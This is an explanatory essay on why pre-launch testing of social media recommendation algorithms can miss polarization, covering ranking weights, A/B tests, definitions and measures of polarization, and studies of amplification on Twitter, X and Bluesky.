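# Why testing recommendation algorithms before launch often misses polarization that emerges at scale

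## How recommendation algorithms are built and tested before launch

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders the items a user sees on an online platform, such as the posts in a social media feed or the next video in a queue. Facebook, Instagram, X (formerly Twitter) and their competitors change their recommenders all the time. Engineers usually test a change on records of past behaviour and then on a small share of real users before releasing it to everyone. Many critics and some researchers believe that recommenders can spread divisive content (posts that express or provoke hostility between political or social groups) and drive political groups apart. They also believe that a change may do this at full scale even though its tests found no problem. Others doubt that recommenders have much political effect at all. How far a test that found no problem can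 be trusted depends on how the recommender builds a feed and on what engineers record at each stage of testing.

### From candidate posts to a feed

The process starts with gathering candidate posts. Facebook collects what a user's friends, Pages and groups have shared, leaves out posts flagged for breaking the rules, and uses a lightweight model to cut the rest to about 500, according to *Facebook Feed AI system*, Meta's public description of its feed. X draws on a wider pool, adding posts from strangers to recent posts from accounts the user follows. A model retrieves the strangers' posts from across the platform by comparing them with the user's past activity, as X (2026) explains in the notes to its published code.

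A larger model then predicts what the user would do with each candidate. Most of these predictions concern engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. X's model estimates fifteen probabilities for every post, including the chances that the user will like it, reply to it, linger on it, block its author or report it. The main input is the user's history of such actions.

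Fifteen numbers cannot order a feed, so the system combines them into one. The usual method is a weighted sum, which engineers call a value model:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action, w₁ is the weight the company assigns to that action, and so on. X gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports, which push a post down. In August 2026, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed rough values for some of the positive weights from Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson's reading of the code. A like counts for 0.5, a repost for 1, a follow for 4, a reply for 5, and copying a post's link for 20.

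In a hypothetical example, a user has a 12% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 2% chance of reposting it. With X's weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 1 for a repost, the post scores 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.13. A second post has a 4% chance of a like, 4% of a reply and 1% of a repost, so it scores 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.23. The second post ranks higher even though the user is a third as likely to like it, and its score is the same whether the expected replies are friendly or angry. If the weight on replies were cut from 5 to 1, the scores would be 0.09 and 0.07, and the first post would rank higher.

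Instagram sets the weights in its recommendation algorithm largely through live experiments, as Chen, Wang and colleagues explain in *Baseline and Incremental* (2026). An automated search tries different combinations of weights on real users and keeps those that do best on a few main metrics.

After scoring the candidates, the system sorts them and makes final adjustments. X lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, and Facebook breaks up runs of videos. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and industry veterans, calls this stage re-ranking. The report notes that re-ranking can serve the company's longer-term interest, since a monotonous feed may hold people's attention today but bore them over a year.

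As the user scrolls, the platform records what happens and adds it to the history that forms part of the model's input on the next visit. Engineers also use these records to retrain the prediction models, and Meta says its models and their inputs change frequently as the system learns. A recommender therefore learns partly from behaviour that its earlier recommendations helped cause.

A proposed change can affect any part of this chain, for example by adding a source of candidates, improving a prediction model or changing a weight. Platforms tend to adjust their weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an analysis of code that Twitter made public in 2023. The set of predictions changes too. X's 2026 list includes whether a user will pause over a post, which the 2023 formula apparently left out.

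### One change and its tests

"Pre-launch" testing here means every test run before a change reaches all users, including the live test on a small share of them. Companies differ in the details and skip some stages, but they usually test in the following order.

| Stage | Who gets the new version | What engineers observe | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Nobody | How well the new version predicts or orders actions already on record | Whether the idea deserves a live test |
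| Simulation (sometimes) | Artificial users or artificial feeds | How the new version behaves under assumed conditions | Which designs to drop or adjust |
| A/B test | A random few percent of users | Differences in engagement and other metrics between new and old | Whether to launch |
| Wider rollout | A growing share of users | Faults and sudden drops in metrics | Whether to continue, pause or reverse |
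| Full launch | Everyone | Trends over time | Whether to keep or retune the change |
| Holdout (sometimes) | Everyone except a small group | The lasting difference between that group and the rest | Whether the benefit was real and still holds |

Chen and colleagues, who work at Meta, document one change closely enough to follow it through several of these stages. Instagram's score already included the predicted probability that a viewer would share a post outside the app. Some people share a great deal whatever they see, so the engineers proposed an extra term that gives a post more credit when the prediction exceeds the viewer's own usual rate. With p for the prediction and b for the usual rate, the term is

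p × σ(logit p − logit b)

where logit turns a probability into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ turns the difference back into a number between 0 and 1. A post with a 2% predicted chance of sharing earns about 0.013 if the viewer normally shares 1% of posts, and about 0.007 if the viewer normally shares 4%. The system multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the score. Nothing in the formula refers to politics, but it alters which posts reach the top of a feed, political posts included. Because the score is a formula and not a trained model, engineers can put such a term live within hours and remove it as fast.

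Offline evaluation comes first because it requires few resources and doesn't expose users to a flawed system. In its standard form, engineers train a model on the earlier part of a log of user behavior and check how well it predicts the later part. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, cite a count showing that more than 70% of published recommender studies rely on this method. They add that it is useful only if its results predict how a system performs with live users. However, a log records only how people behaved under an earlier system.

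Instagram's engineers used their logs for a narrower check, measuring how closely each prediction tracked the viewer's past habits in a sample from one week of ranking records. They reasoned that a close match meant there was habit to correct for. External sharing ranked ninth of the ten actions they checked, with a correlation of 0.245 (liking ranked first, at 0.687). The recorded sharing rate was zero for 89% of the impressions, so there was little habit to measure. The live test still went well. Chen and colleagues concluded that the offline check should be used to weed out poor ideas but not to rank good ones. They judged their terms online because an effect depends on how users respond, which a replay of old logs cannot measure.

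Simulation played a small part in the same project. Some terms compare a post with the other candidates in a single feed request, and the engineers generated artificial requests to find the most stable summary statistic for those terms. The simulation ranked the statistics correctly by stability, but they varied up to 68 times more in real requests than in simulated ones. More ambitious simulations add artificial users who click, post and change their minds. The results depend on how well the programmers' assumptions match real people.

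The most influential test is the A/B test, in which software randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one. This makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, habits and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the version they received is the likely cause. In the external-sharing experiment, each group received 3% of traffic, and the engineers compared results over seven days. Compared with the existing score, the extra term raised external shares by 21.05% and sessions (separate visits to the app) by 0.041%. The margin of error for sessions was about 0.020 percentage points either way, so even this very small gain was distinguishable from zero. The term went live the day after the comparison ended. It was approved on the basis of a separate figure, a 0.030% gain in sessions for the bundle of changes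 that included it.

Six such experiments gave Chen and colleagues 270 comparisons, of which chance alone would make about fourteen look like real effects. They therefore decided in advance which metrics alone would count as evidence for each term. This guards well against false alarms, but an effect outside those metrics has little chance of counting. Launch review at Instagram does look at a wider set of metrics, with guardrails that a change must not breach. Still, five of the six terms were approved for their effects on sessions, time spent or impressions (the number of posts displayed). The sixth was approved because it raised a measure of viewers' interest in posts from accounts they did not follow, even though time spent in the feed fell by 0.118%.

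Companies prefer such metrics partly for commercial reasons. Moehring and colleagues write that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, which suit a business that sells advertising.

After a good A/B result, a company commonly moves more users to the new version in steps until everyone has it. Engineers can then only compare this month's platform with last month's, when the news, the season and many other features were different. A holdout keeps some users on the old version for comparison, and Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run holdouts of twelve months or more.

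Later measurements can overturn a launch result. Another term in Instagram's score favoured posts likely to hold a given viewer longer than the average viewer. Instagram launched it after a test showed a 0.066% gain in sessions and a repeat test confirmed the result. Eight weeks later the gain was 0.009%, indistinguishable from zero, although the term still raised time spent in the feed by 0.218%. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the constant retuning of the other weights in the score. Selection may also have contributed, since teams launch the changes whose measured gains happened to be high.

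### The argument about polarization

The case for distrusting clean tests, where polarization is concerned, runs in four steps.

1. Companies base launch decisions on these tests.
2. The tests measure mostly short-term engagement, one user at a time, on a platform that the old version still runs.
3. Polarization may arise through slow change in people, through interaction between users, and through changes in what people post.
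4. So a clean test is weak evidence that a full launch will not polarize.

The Instagram record supports step 1 for one company, which tests every new term in a live randomized experiment. Companies also launch or block changes for legal, commercial and reputational reasons. For the argument to hold, test results only need to have a large influence on these decisions.

In a seven-day test of user sessions, engineers average an outcome over the users in each group and compare the averages. This calculation leaves out how users affect one another. The test is also small. If 3% of users have the new version, nearly everyone whose posts they read still has the old one and writes for an audience that has it too. A company could survey its test groups about politics or count hostile posts in their feeds, and some recommenders already use survey responses. That would widen what a test measures,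 but the test would still be short and small.

Researchers dispute step 3. Moehring and colleagues argue that creators adapt what they make to whatever the recommender rewards. They also argue that harms to society as a whole tend to come from feedback loops between a recommender and its users, other platforms and institutions, and tend to be hard to reverse. These are reasons to think that such a process could happen, but they don't establish that it does, or that its effect is large compared with other things that divide people politically, such as parties, television and events. If recommenders add very little to polarization, most tests that find no problem are correct.

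Step 4 holds even if that possibility is true, because it concerns what the tests can show, not whether harm occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmless change passes its tests 95% of the time, and a polarizing change passes 80% of the time because the tests are poor at detecting polarization. Someone who thought beforehand that the change had a 30% chance of polarizing users should lower that estimate to about 27% after a clean result. If the tests passed only 20% of polarizing changes, the same result would lower it to about 8%. With the poor tests, a sceptic who started at 2% ends at 1.7%, so although the sceptic may well be right to expect no harm, hardly any of that confidence comes from the tests.

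## What polarization means and how it is measured

A test can detect polarization only if someone has defined it, and the word has many meanings. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine senses that concern opinions alone, which they call a starter set. Four broader notions matter for judging a recommender: how far apart people are on issues, how closely their opinions align with parties, how they feel about the other party, and what false beliefs they hold about it. A change to a feed could affect any one of these without changing the others.

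### Disagreement and sorting

Issue polarization is division over policy, and even this narrow term can mean several things. Suppose researchers place everyone's view on taxes on a line from 0 to 1. Polarization could then mean the distance between the two most extreme people, or everyone's average distance from the mean. It could also mean the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican, which Bramson and colleagues call group divergence, or how much members of each party agree with one another. Bramson and colleagues distinguish nine senses of polarization and argue that, for any two of them, one can construct a case in which polarization rises in one sense and stays the same or falls in the other.

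Some of these measures require dividing people into groups, and the result depends on how researchers define the groups. *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to split people into two clusters whose members answer policy questions as similarly as possible, whatever party they support. The data are answers to fourteen questions in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the clusters rose from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, but the only sustained increase was between 2008 and 2020.

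Young and colleagues avoided party labels because of partisan sorting, in which liberals gather in one party and conservatives in the other. Sorting can widen the gap between parties even if nobody changes an opinion. In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina uses an imaginary electorate of 300 people to distinguish sorting from changes in opinion. In the last two columns below, each liberal counts as −1, each moderate as 0 and each conservative as +1.

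| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between party averages | Variance of all opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Polarization without sorting | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | None | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Sorting without polarization | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives | 2.0 | 0.67 |

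When the middle disappears, the gap between Democrats and Republicans stays at 0.8. When 30 liberal Republicans and 30 conservative Democrats swap parties, the gap rises to 2.0, even though no one's views have changed. A team that tracked only this gap would miss the polarization in the first case and mistake party sorting for polarization in the second.

Fiorina argues that the American public has mostly sorted and polarized little, because the share of people in the middle has not shrunk. Young and colleagues find that the public has done both. They also object to measuring polarization by the size of the middle, since a society in which everyone held the same strong opinion would have no middle but would not be divided.

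Mason (2015) argues that sorting has increased social polarization among Americans more than it has made their positions extreme. If so, a feed that showed people which party shares their existing opinions could raise hostility without changing their opinions on policy.

### Feelings and false beliefs about the other side

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate each party from 0 to 100. Ratings above 50 are favourable, ratings below 50 are unfavourable, and 50 is neutral. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50. Where there are more than two parties, researchers often subtract the average rating of the other parties from the rating of the person's own party (Campos and Federico, 2025,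 *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*). A voter who gives their own party 80 and three rivals 60, 30 and 15 has a gap of 45.

In the American election survey, the average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party grew from 22.7 points in 1978 to 49.5 in 2024, according to figures from the University of Arizona. Ratings of people's own party barely changed (70.7 and 70.1), while ratings of the other party fell from 48.0 to 20.6. The size of this fall depends on how people are surveyed. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) separates interviews from forms that people fill in alone, and in interviews the rating of the other party fell less, from 48 to 26. Ratings are 6 to 8 points lower on the forms, apparently because people soften their views when talking to an interviewer.

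It is less clear what the ratings refer to. In an experiment described by Campos and Federico, Druckman and Levendusky (2019) varied whether people rated the opposing party, its politicians or its voters. People felt warmer towards the voters than towards the party or its politicians, so the standard question may largely measure feelings about politicians. In *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2022) add that vague questions encourage people to answer from inaccurate stereotypes, which exaggerates hostility. A low rating is also not evidence of hatred. Good Authority suggests that cooler feelings are a reasonable response to parties that have moved apart.

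Campos and Federico propose nine questions in place of two. These cover othering (the belief that the two parties' supporters are fundamentally different), aversion (disliking and avoiding the other side) and moralization (seeing one's own partisanship as an expression of fundamental values). The three parts correlate differently with anti-democratic attitudes and support for political violence, so a single warmth score may miss the part linked to a given harm. *Measuring affective polarization* (2026), a review in *Political Psychology*, also lists the target, the dimension and the survey method among choices that look harmless but can yield substantially different results.

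These choices would also affect a recommender test. A new version that filled feeds with outrageous politicians might lower users' ratings of "the Republican Party" without changing how they feel about their Republican neighbours. The team has to decide whether that counts as harm before it picks the question.

Polarization also includes misperceptions of the other side, which researchers can check against facts. In *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) found that Americans think 38% of Republicans earn over $250,000 a year, when 2% do, and that 32% of Democrats are lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when 6% are. *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than Most Believe*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that each party's supporters also overestimate how much the other's dislike and dehumanize them. People make a similar error about social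 media users. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) found that the overestimate was large and consistent across three studies.

A recommender could plausibly contribute to such errors just by showing unrepresentative people, even if every post were accurate. To measure the effect, a team would ask users for estimates and compare them with the true figures. Asking people how divided their country is would be a poor substitute. Young and colleagues criticize a well-known index built on that question because people overestimate the distance between political groups.

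### When the average change is zero

Suppose a new version of a feed moves half its users 0.2 standard deviations (SD) to the left on immigration and the other half 0.2 SD to the right, where the SD measures how widely people's opinions differ. The mean change is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0, so an A/B test that compares average opinion finds no effect, regardless of how the distance between the left and right camps changes. The camps end up 0.4 SD further apart if users on the left moved left and users on the right moved right, and 0.4 SD closer together if each camp moved toward the other. If the direction was unrelated to users' earlier politics, the distance stays the same.

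An analysis that estimates the effect separately for each camp can tell these cases apart. Statisticians call it an interaction model:

opinion = a + b × new + c × right + d × (new × right)

Here "new" is 1 for users who received the new version and 0 for the rest, and "right" is 1 for users who leaned right before the test. The effect is b on left-leaning users and b + d on right-leaning users. In the polarizing case, b = −0.2 and b + d = +0.2, so the distance between the camps has grown by d = 0.4.

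Young and colleagues used the same method to study change over time, comparing years instead of feed versions. They found that their two clusters had moved apart on all fourteen issues. On seven of these, both clusters had moved in the same direction but at different speeds. Groups can therefore also move apart while the average shifts clearly one way, and a team that saw only the average might report only a modest shift in opinion.

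To use the interaction model, engineers need each user's political leaning from before the test. Otherwise, users who change sides during the test will produce the sorting artefact in Fiorina's table. Engineers also need four times as many users to estimate d as precisely as the overall average, because with two camps of equal size, the margin of error on d is twice as large.

A team that does not know its users' politics could compare the variance of opinion under the two versions. If the camps began 1 SD apart and ended 1.4 SD apart, and the spread within each camp stayed the same, the total variance would rise by 24%. But variance also rises when opinions scatter at random. Young and colleagues point out that a society split into two mildly but consistently opposed camps can have less variance than one whose members hold random opinions.

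When measuring affective polarization, analysts can easily avoid this cancellation by averaging the gap between each person's ratings of their own party and the other party. That gap widens whether a Democrat cools towards Republicans or a Republican cools towards Democrats. If analysts instead average everyone's rating of one party, opposite changes can cancel out. For example, if Democrats lower their rating of the Republican Party from 30 to 20 while an equal number of Republicans raise theirs from 70 to 80, the average stays at 50.

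*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) treats polarization as a collective outcome of interaction between people, so effects on individuals may not add up to the effect on a society. Splitting the results by party doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't change who receives the new version or for how long.

### What logs leave out, and what teams use instead

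A platform's logs record what users do, but the same action can reflect opposite attitudes. For example, a user may reply to a politician from the other party out of contempt or curiosity. Logs also record who follows and reads whom, which may reveal two groups that never interact. Bramson and colleagues treat this separation as a possible cause or symptom of polarized opinion, but not as a form of it.

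What users write is more informative, but they write little. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of participants in a six-month experiment with alternative ranking algorithms. The participants saw 196 million items and wrote 1.2 million posts and comments, about one for every 160 items they saw.

Teams that want to measure polarization must ask users about it or rely on a proxy that is easier to record. The common proxies all score posts. These scores measure almost directly whether a recommender spreads divisive content. But unless exposure to high-scoring posts changes attitudes, they are not useful for judging whether the recommender drives groups apart.

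**Toxicity scores.** A toxicity classifier is a model that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or abusive. The best known, Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, now also scores qualities such as compassion and reasoning. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Budak, 2026), a lecture about the work behind that experiment, lists reliance on toxicity scores among the difficulties, along with constructing outcome measures. A toxicity score can miss polite contempt, such as "People who vote that way should not be raising children," which contains no insult or swear word. It may also be high for friends trading obscenities about a football match.

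Some evidence links toxicity to attitudes. One of the ranking algorithms that Stray and colleagues tested used Perspective's scores to move insults and moral outrage down and "bridging" posts up, and it reduced affective polarization. But an algorithm that only added news to the feed also reduced it, so toxicity is at most one of the influences on affective polarization. A post by a family protesting a death in police custody is likely to express moral outrage, and the score doesn't measure whether the outrage is warranted.

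With **out-group hostility labels**, people or models mark posts that attack a political or social group other than the author's own. These labels measure affective polarization more closely than tone alone does, because they also take into account whom the hostility targets. Someone must decide which groups matter and which one the author belongs to. The labels also miss the effect of selecting which posts a reader sees. A stream of accurate reports about crimes by the other party's supporters may contain no hostile sentence and still distort a reader's idea of who those supporters are.

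The best evidence of a link between polarizing posts and thermometer ratings comes from an experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, who moved down posts they considered polarizing. Stray and colleagues report that this narrowed the thermometer gap by 2.1 degrees. A rule that counts every attack on a party as hostility will also count some posts that hold officials to account. For example, "The governor's party knew the water was unsafe and did nothing" attacks a party but may be true. Limiting the label to attacks on ordinary supporters would spare most such posts, but it would also exclude attacks on politicians, whom people may mainly have in mind when they give thermometer ratings.

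**Language-model classifiers.** A general language model can apply any definition a team writes down, without thousands of training examples. In one of the algorithms that Stray and colleagues tested, a model predicted whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. Such predictions could reflect the same caricatures of the average Republican that Ahler and Sood found in the public.

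The evidence for this use is weaker. Neither that algorithm nor another that used a language model to find posts challenging political stereotypes produced a statistically significant reduction in polarization by itself. However, each had only about 1,400 users, too few to rule out a small effect. Approval from both parties is also a hard standard for protest to meet. A call to repeal a law that only one party supports is likely to fail because of its position, however courteous the wording.

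Such errors could mislead a launch decision. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of hostile posts but also wrongly flag 30% of angry protest posts and 2% of everything else. If 3% of posts in the old feed are hostile and 5% are protest, it flags 2.7% + 1.5% + 1.8% = 6.0% of the feed. If a new version doubles the share of protest posts to 10% and leaves hostile posts at 3%, the flagged share rises to about 7.4%. It also rises to about 7.4% if a new version raises hostile posts to 4.5% and leaves protest posts at 5%. Engineers who see only the flagged share cannot tell the two versions apart. The classifier's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, because it is right about 96% of posts in the old feed. The team would have to check its errors on protest posts separately.

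### Whether measurement is now cheap enough

Defenders of testing can point out that newer methods address these problems. A platform can place a survey question in the feed, and a language model can label millions of posts, far more than anyone could pay people to read. Stray and colleagues did both from outside the companies, using a browser extension that inserted one question a week. A company could do more in its own app, so cost is no longer a convincing reason to leave attitudes out of a test.

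Asking one question at a time makes it hard to use measures that need several answers. A thermometer gap takes two ratings, Campos and Federico's scale takes nine questions and Young and colleagues' clusters took fourteen. Stray and colleagues rotated five questions, so each participant saw a given question about once every five weeks. Respondents also drop out. Stray and colleagues' longer surveys drew 16,823 responses at sign-up, 5,700 before the November 2024 election and 3,739 before the January inauguration. They found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, which keeps the comparison fair, though those who stay to the end may be unusual. A platform would have to check for uneven dropout in every test, because a more irritating feed could drive away the users whose answers would have shown the harm.

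Some survey faults matter less in an A/B test than in a long-run trend. If answering alone lowers every rating by seven points, the difference between the two groups stays the same. An A/B test does not, however, correct for a question that measures the wrong thing. If users think of politicians when they rate a party, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how the feed affects feelings about politicians, but no information about feelings towards ordinary voters.

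The same goes for classifiers. Labelling ten million posts instead of ten thousand would measure the 7.4% in the example more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether protest or hostility had caused it. To learn whether a score can stand in for attitudes, a team would need to run the classifier and the survey together in many experiments and see whether the changes that lower the score also narrow the gap. Stray and colleagues compared five algorithms, which is too few to settle this. A company that constantly tests ranking changes could collect the evidence much faster if it asked the survey questions each time.

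## Why engagement metrics can count divisive content as a success

Launch tests mostly measure engagement, and hostile posts can raise it. We can conclude from this that recommenders polarize people only if three separate claims are true: that a recommender shows users more divisive content than they would otherwise see, that users do not want it, and that seeing it changes how they feel about the other side. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a user may enjoy a post mocking the other party and become more hostile, or may hate the post and forget it within the hour.

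### How an accurate prediction can favour a hostile post

Two hypothetical posts discuss a new tax. One calmly explains how the tax works, and the other calls its supporters thieves. The table gives a model's predictions for one user and the resulting weighted scores.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with replies weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
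| Hostile post | 5% | 3% | 0.08 | 0.20 |

When replies and likes count equally, the calm post ranks higher. The posts tie at 0.125 when a reply is worth 2.5 likes, and the hostile post ranks higher when a reply is worth more than that. The weights for X reported in August 2026 make a reply worth ten likes.

Suppose the predictions are exactly right. Of every 1,000 people who see the calm post, 100 like it and 10 reply. The hostile post gets 50 likes and 30 replies. Offline evaluation shows no problem, because the new weight doesn't change the predictions. In an A/B test, where the hostile post replaces the calm one, replies triple and the weighted total rises from 150 to 200 per 1,000 views. The team raised the weight to get more replies, so it records a success. If every action counted equally, the total would fall from 110 to 80, but the team accepted fewer likes when it changed the weight.

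A heavy weight on replies raises any post that attracts them, including a neighbour's request for a plumber, which may also get more replies than likes. Divisive posts benefit only if they attract heavily weighted actions at an unusually high rate. Companies can offset this advantage with negative weights, like those X gives to predicted blocks and reports. If users were half a percentage point more likely to report the hostile post than the calm one, and a report counted for −10, the hostile post's lead of 0.05 would disappear. That works only if annoyed users report posts instead of arguing with them.

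### Shown more often than what?

Amplification is the extra exposure a recommender gives to some content compared with a stated baseline, and its size depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose 6% of the posts in a recommended feed are hostile. If hostile posts make up 5% of what the user's followed accounts publish, the recommender amplifies them by 20%. If they make up 3% of everything on the platform, it amplifies them by 100%. If the previous version of the recommender also filled 6% of the feed with them, the new version does not amplify them. An A/B test comparing the two versions would therefore show no change, even though both show users hostile posts at twice the platform-wide rate.

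Outside researchers usually use a reverse-chronological feed, which lists the newest posts from accounts the user follows, as their baseline. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this in their audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter's recommender had picked for each person. They also retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in one shuffled list and rated the emotions each author expressed. For political tweets, they also judged how far left or right the tweet leaned and whether it showed hostility towards a political out-group.

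The recommended tweets were more partisan than the chronological ones by 0.24 SD, and more hostile to an out-group by the same amount. They were also angrier, by 0.47 SD across all tweets and 0.75 SD among political ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen recommended tweet would be more partisan than a randomly chosen chronological one about 57% of the time, and for anger in political tweets the figure would be about 70%. Readers can misjudge an author's tone, so Milli and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4, label the tweets, and they found the same pattern.

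Users choose whom to follow, so comparing the recommended feed with a chronological feed of those accounts separates the recommender's influence from the users' better than counting angry posts would. The chronological feed is still not a neutral standard, because an account that posts twenty times a day takes up twenty times as much of it as one that posts once. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the recommender has shown them, and may learn to write the kind of posts it rewards. Either habit makes the chronological feed more like the recommended one, so the difference between the two understates the recommender's influence.

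Milli and colleagues could observe Twitter's recommender but not change it. William Brady and colleagues built their own on Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets outsiders design feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, the researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds:

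- an engagement-based feed, modelled on those of X and Meta
- a reverse-chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which moved toxic posts and very frequent posters down and constructive posts up.

According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (*Nature*, May 2026), the engagement-based feed contained 13–17% more toxic content than the chronological one. The largest increases were in political content and moral outrage, reaching roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after. The increase was only 5.1% before the election and 23.1% after for a broad category covering all posts about social groups, morality or emotion.

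Any figure for amplification therefore depends on the label, the date and the baseline. The percentages are also relative, so a 15% increase would raise the share of toxic posts in a feed from 4% to 4.6%, or six more posts in every thousand. Even so, the experiment gives better evidence than the Twitter audit that ranking by engagement causes the difference, because the researchers controlled the ranking and assigned it at random. Both studies support the claim that engagement-based ranking shows people more divisive content than a chronological feed does.

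### What users say they want

An engagement-based recommender treats a click or a reply as a sign that the user wants more of the same. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, and one the user reports when asked a stated preference. The two can differ even when users answer honestly. For example, someone who reads every quarrel in a local group to the end may say they would like to see fewer quarrels.

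Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one in their sample. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred those from the recommended feed, by 0.06 SD, but among political tweets they preferred those from the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. Milli and colleagues also cite internal Twitter experiments, which found that people spend more time on the platform with the recommended feed. A launch test would have favoured that feed on time spent, and probably on average satisfaction too if it had surveyed users. Analysts would see the problem with political tweets only if they examined those tweets separately.

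In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X's choice of posts with the general values people live by. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 values that psychologists have tested across cultures, such as tradition, caring and societal security. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Then, using all the posts from accounts each person followed, they estimated how expressing a given value affected a post's chance of reaching the "For You" feed, which X's recommender ranks.

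The comparison used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings of values match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation between people's own values and the values in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their outlook. The average correlation between their own values and the values that X's recommender promoted from those same posts was −0.15. The recommender promoted posts about rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

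The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study found a similar difference between the parties (−0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans), so there may be no mismatch for Republicans. Users noticed little of this. When asked which values they thought X amplified, both groups gave answers that correlated weakly but positively with their own values. A survey question about the feed as a whole might therefore miss the mismatch.

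Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what users did during the 24 hours after the researchers collected their feeds.

| Action on X | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that fit their values, but their replies showed almost no such pattern. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats on X often reply to posts because they disagree with them. The recommender gives replies a high weight (up to 27 times that of a like in the code Twitter published in 2023), counts these objections as interest and shows the user similar posts. Those posts prompt more objections, which widens the mismatch between the user's feed and their values.

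This explanation fits the invented tax example, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on 961 actions by 149 people, and only roughly 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, a news article about the study, goes beyond the data by stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. More than 90% of the actions were likes and reposts, which tended to go to posts that matched users' values.

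A feed can conflict with a user's values without being hostile. A post praising tradition may be friendly, and a person who cares little for tradition may still enjoy photographs of a village festival. The study is good evidence that X's recommender can show users posts that don't match their values, but weaker evidence that it shows them divisive posts they don't want. The Twitter audit provides more direct evidence on the second claim because its participants answered questions about particular tweets.

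Users' answers also depend on whether they are asked about individual posts or the whole platform. In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement-based feed reduced people's enjoyment of the platform after the election. The diversified feed preserved or improved their enjoyment, although they rated its posts as slightly less enjoyable. A team might have kept the engagement-based feed if it had surveyed users about individual posts, but might have dropped it if it had asked about the platform.

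### From seeing hostility to feeling it

Evidence that people see more hostility than they would like does not establish whether seeing it changes them. In the Twitter audit, participants reported feeling 0.17 SD worse about their political out-group and 0.08 SD better about their own side after reading recommended political tweets than after reading chronological ones. They gave these answers about one tweet at a time, immediately after reading it. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that such reactions may not persist, and that longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on affective polarization.

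After eight weeks of the Bluesky experiment, political sectarianism, a measure of hostility towards the other party, had risen only slightly in the engagement-based group, and the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers detected no change in how extreme people's opinions on issues were. These tests were exploratory, meaning they were not the main focus of the study.

People's perceptions of others did change. After the election, users of the engagement-based feed gave higher estimates of how much the parties disliked each other, by about 3.5 to 4.5 points on the survey scale. The Annenberg School found that Americans already overestimate that dislike, so the feed probably made their estimates less accurate. Users were also about 5 points less accurate in judging how acceptable others find toxic political posts, though the error was not in the direction the researchers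 had predicted.

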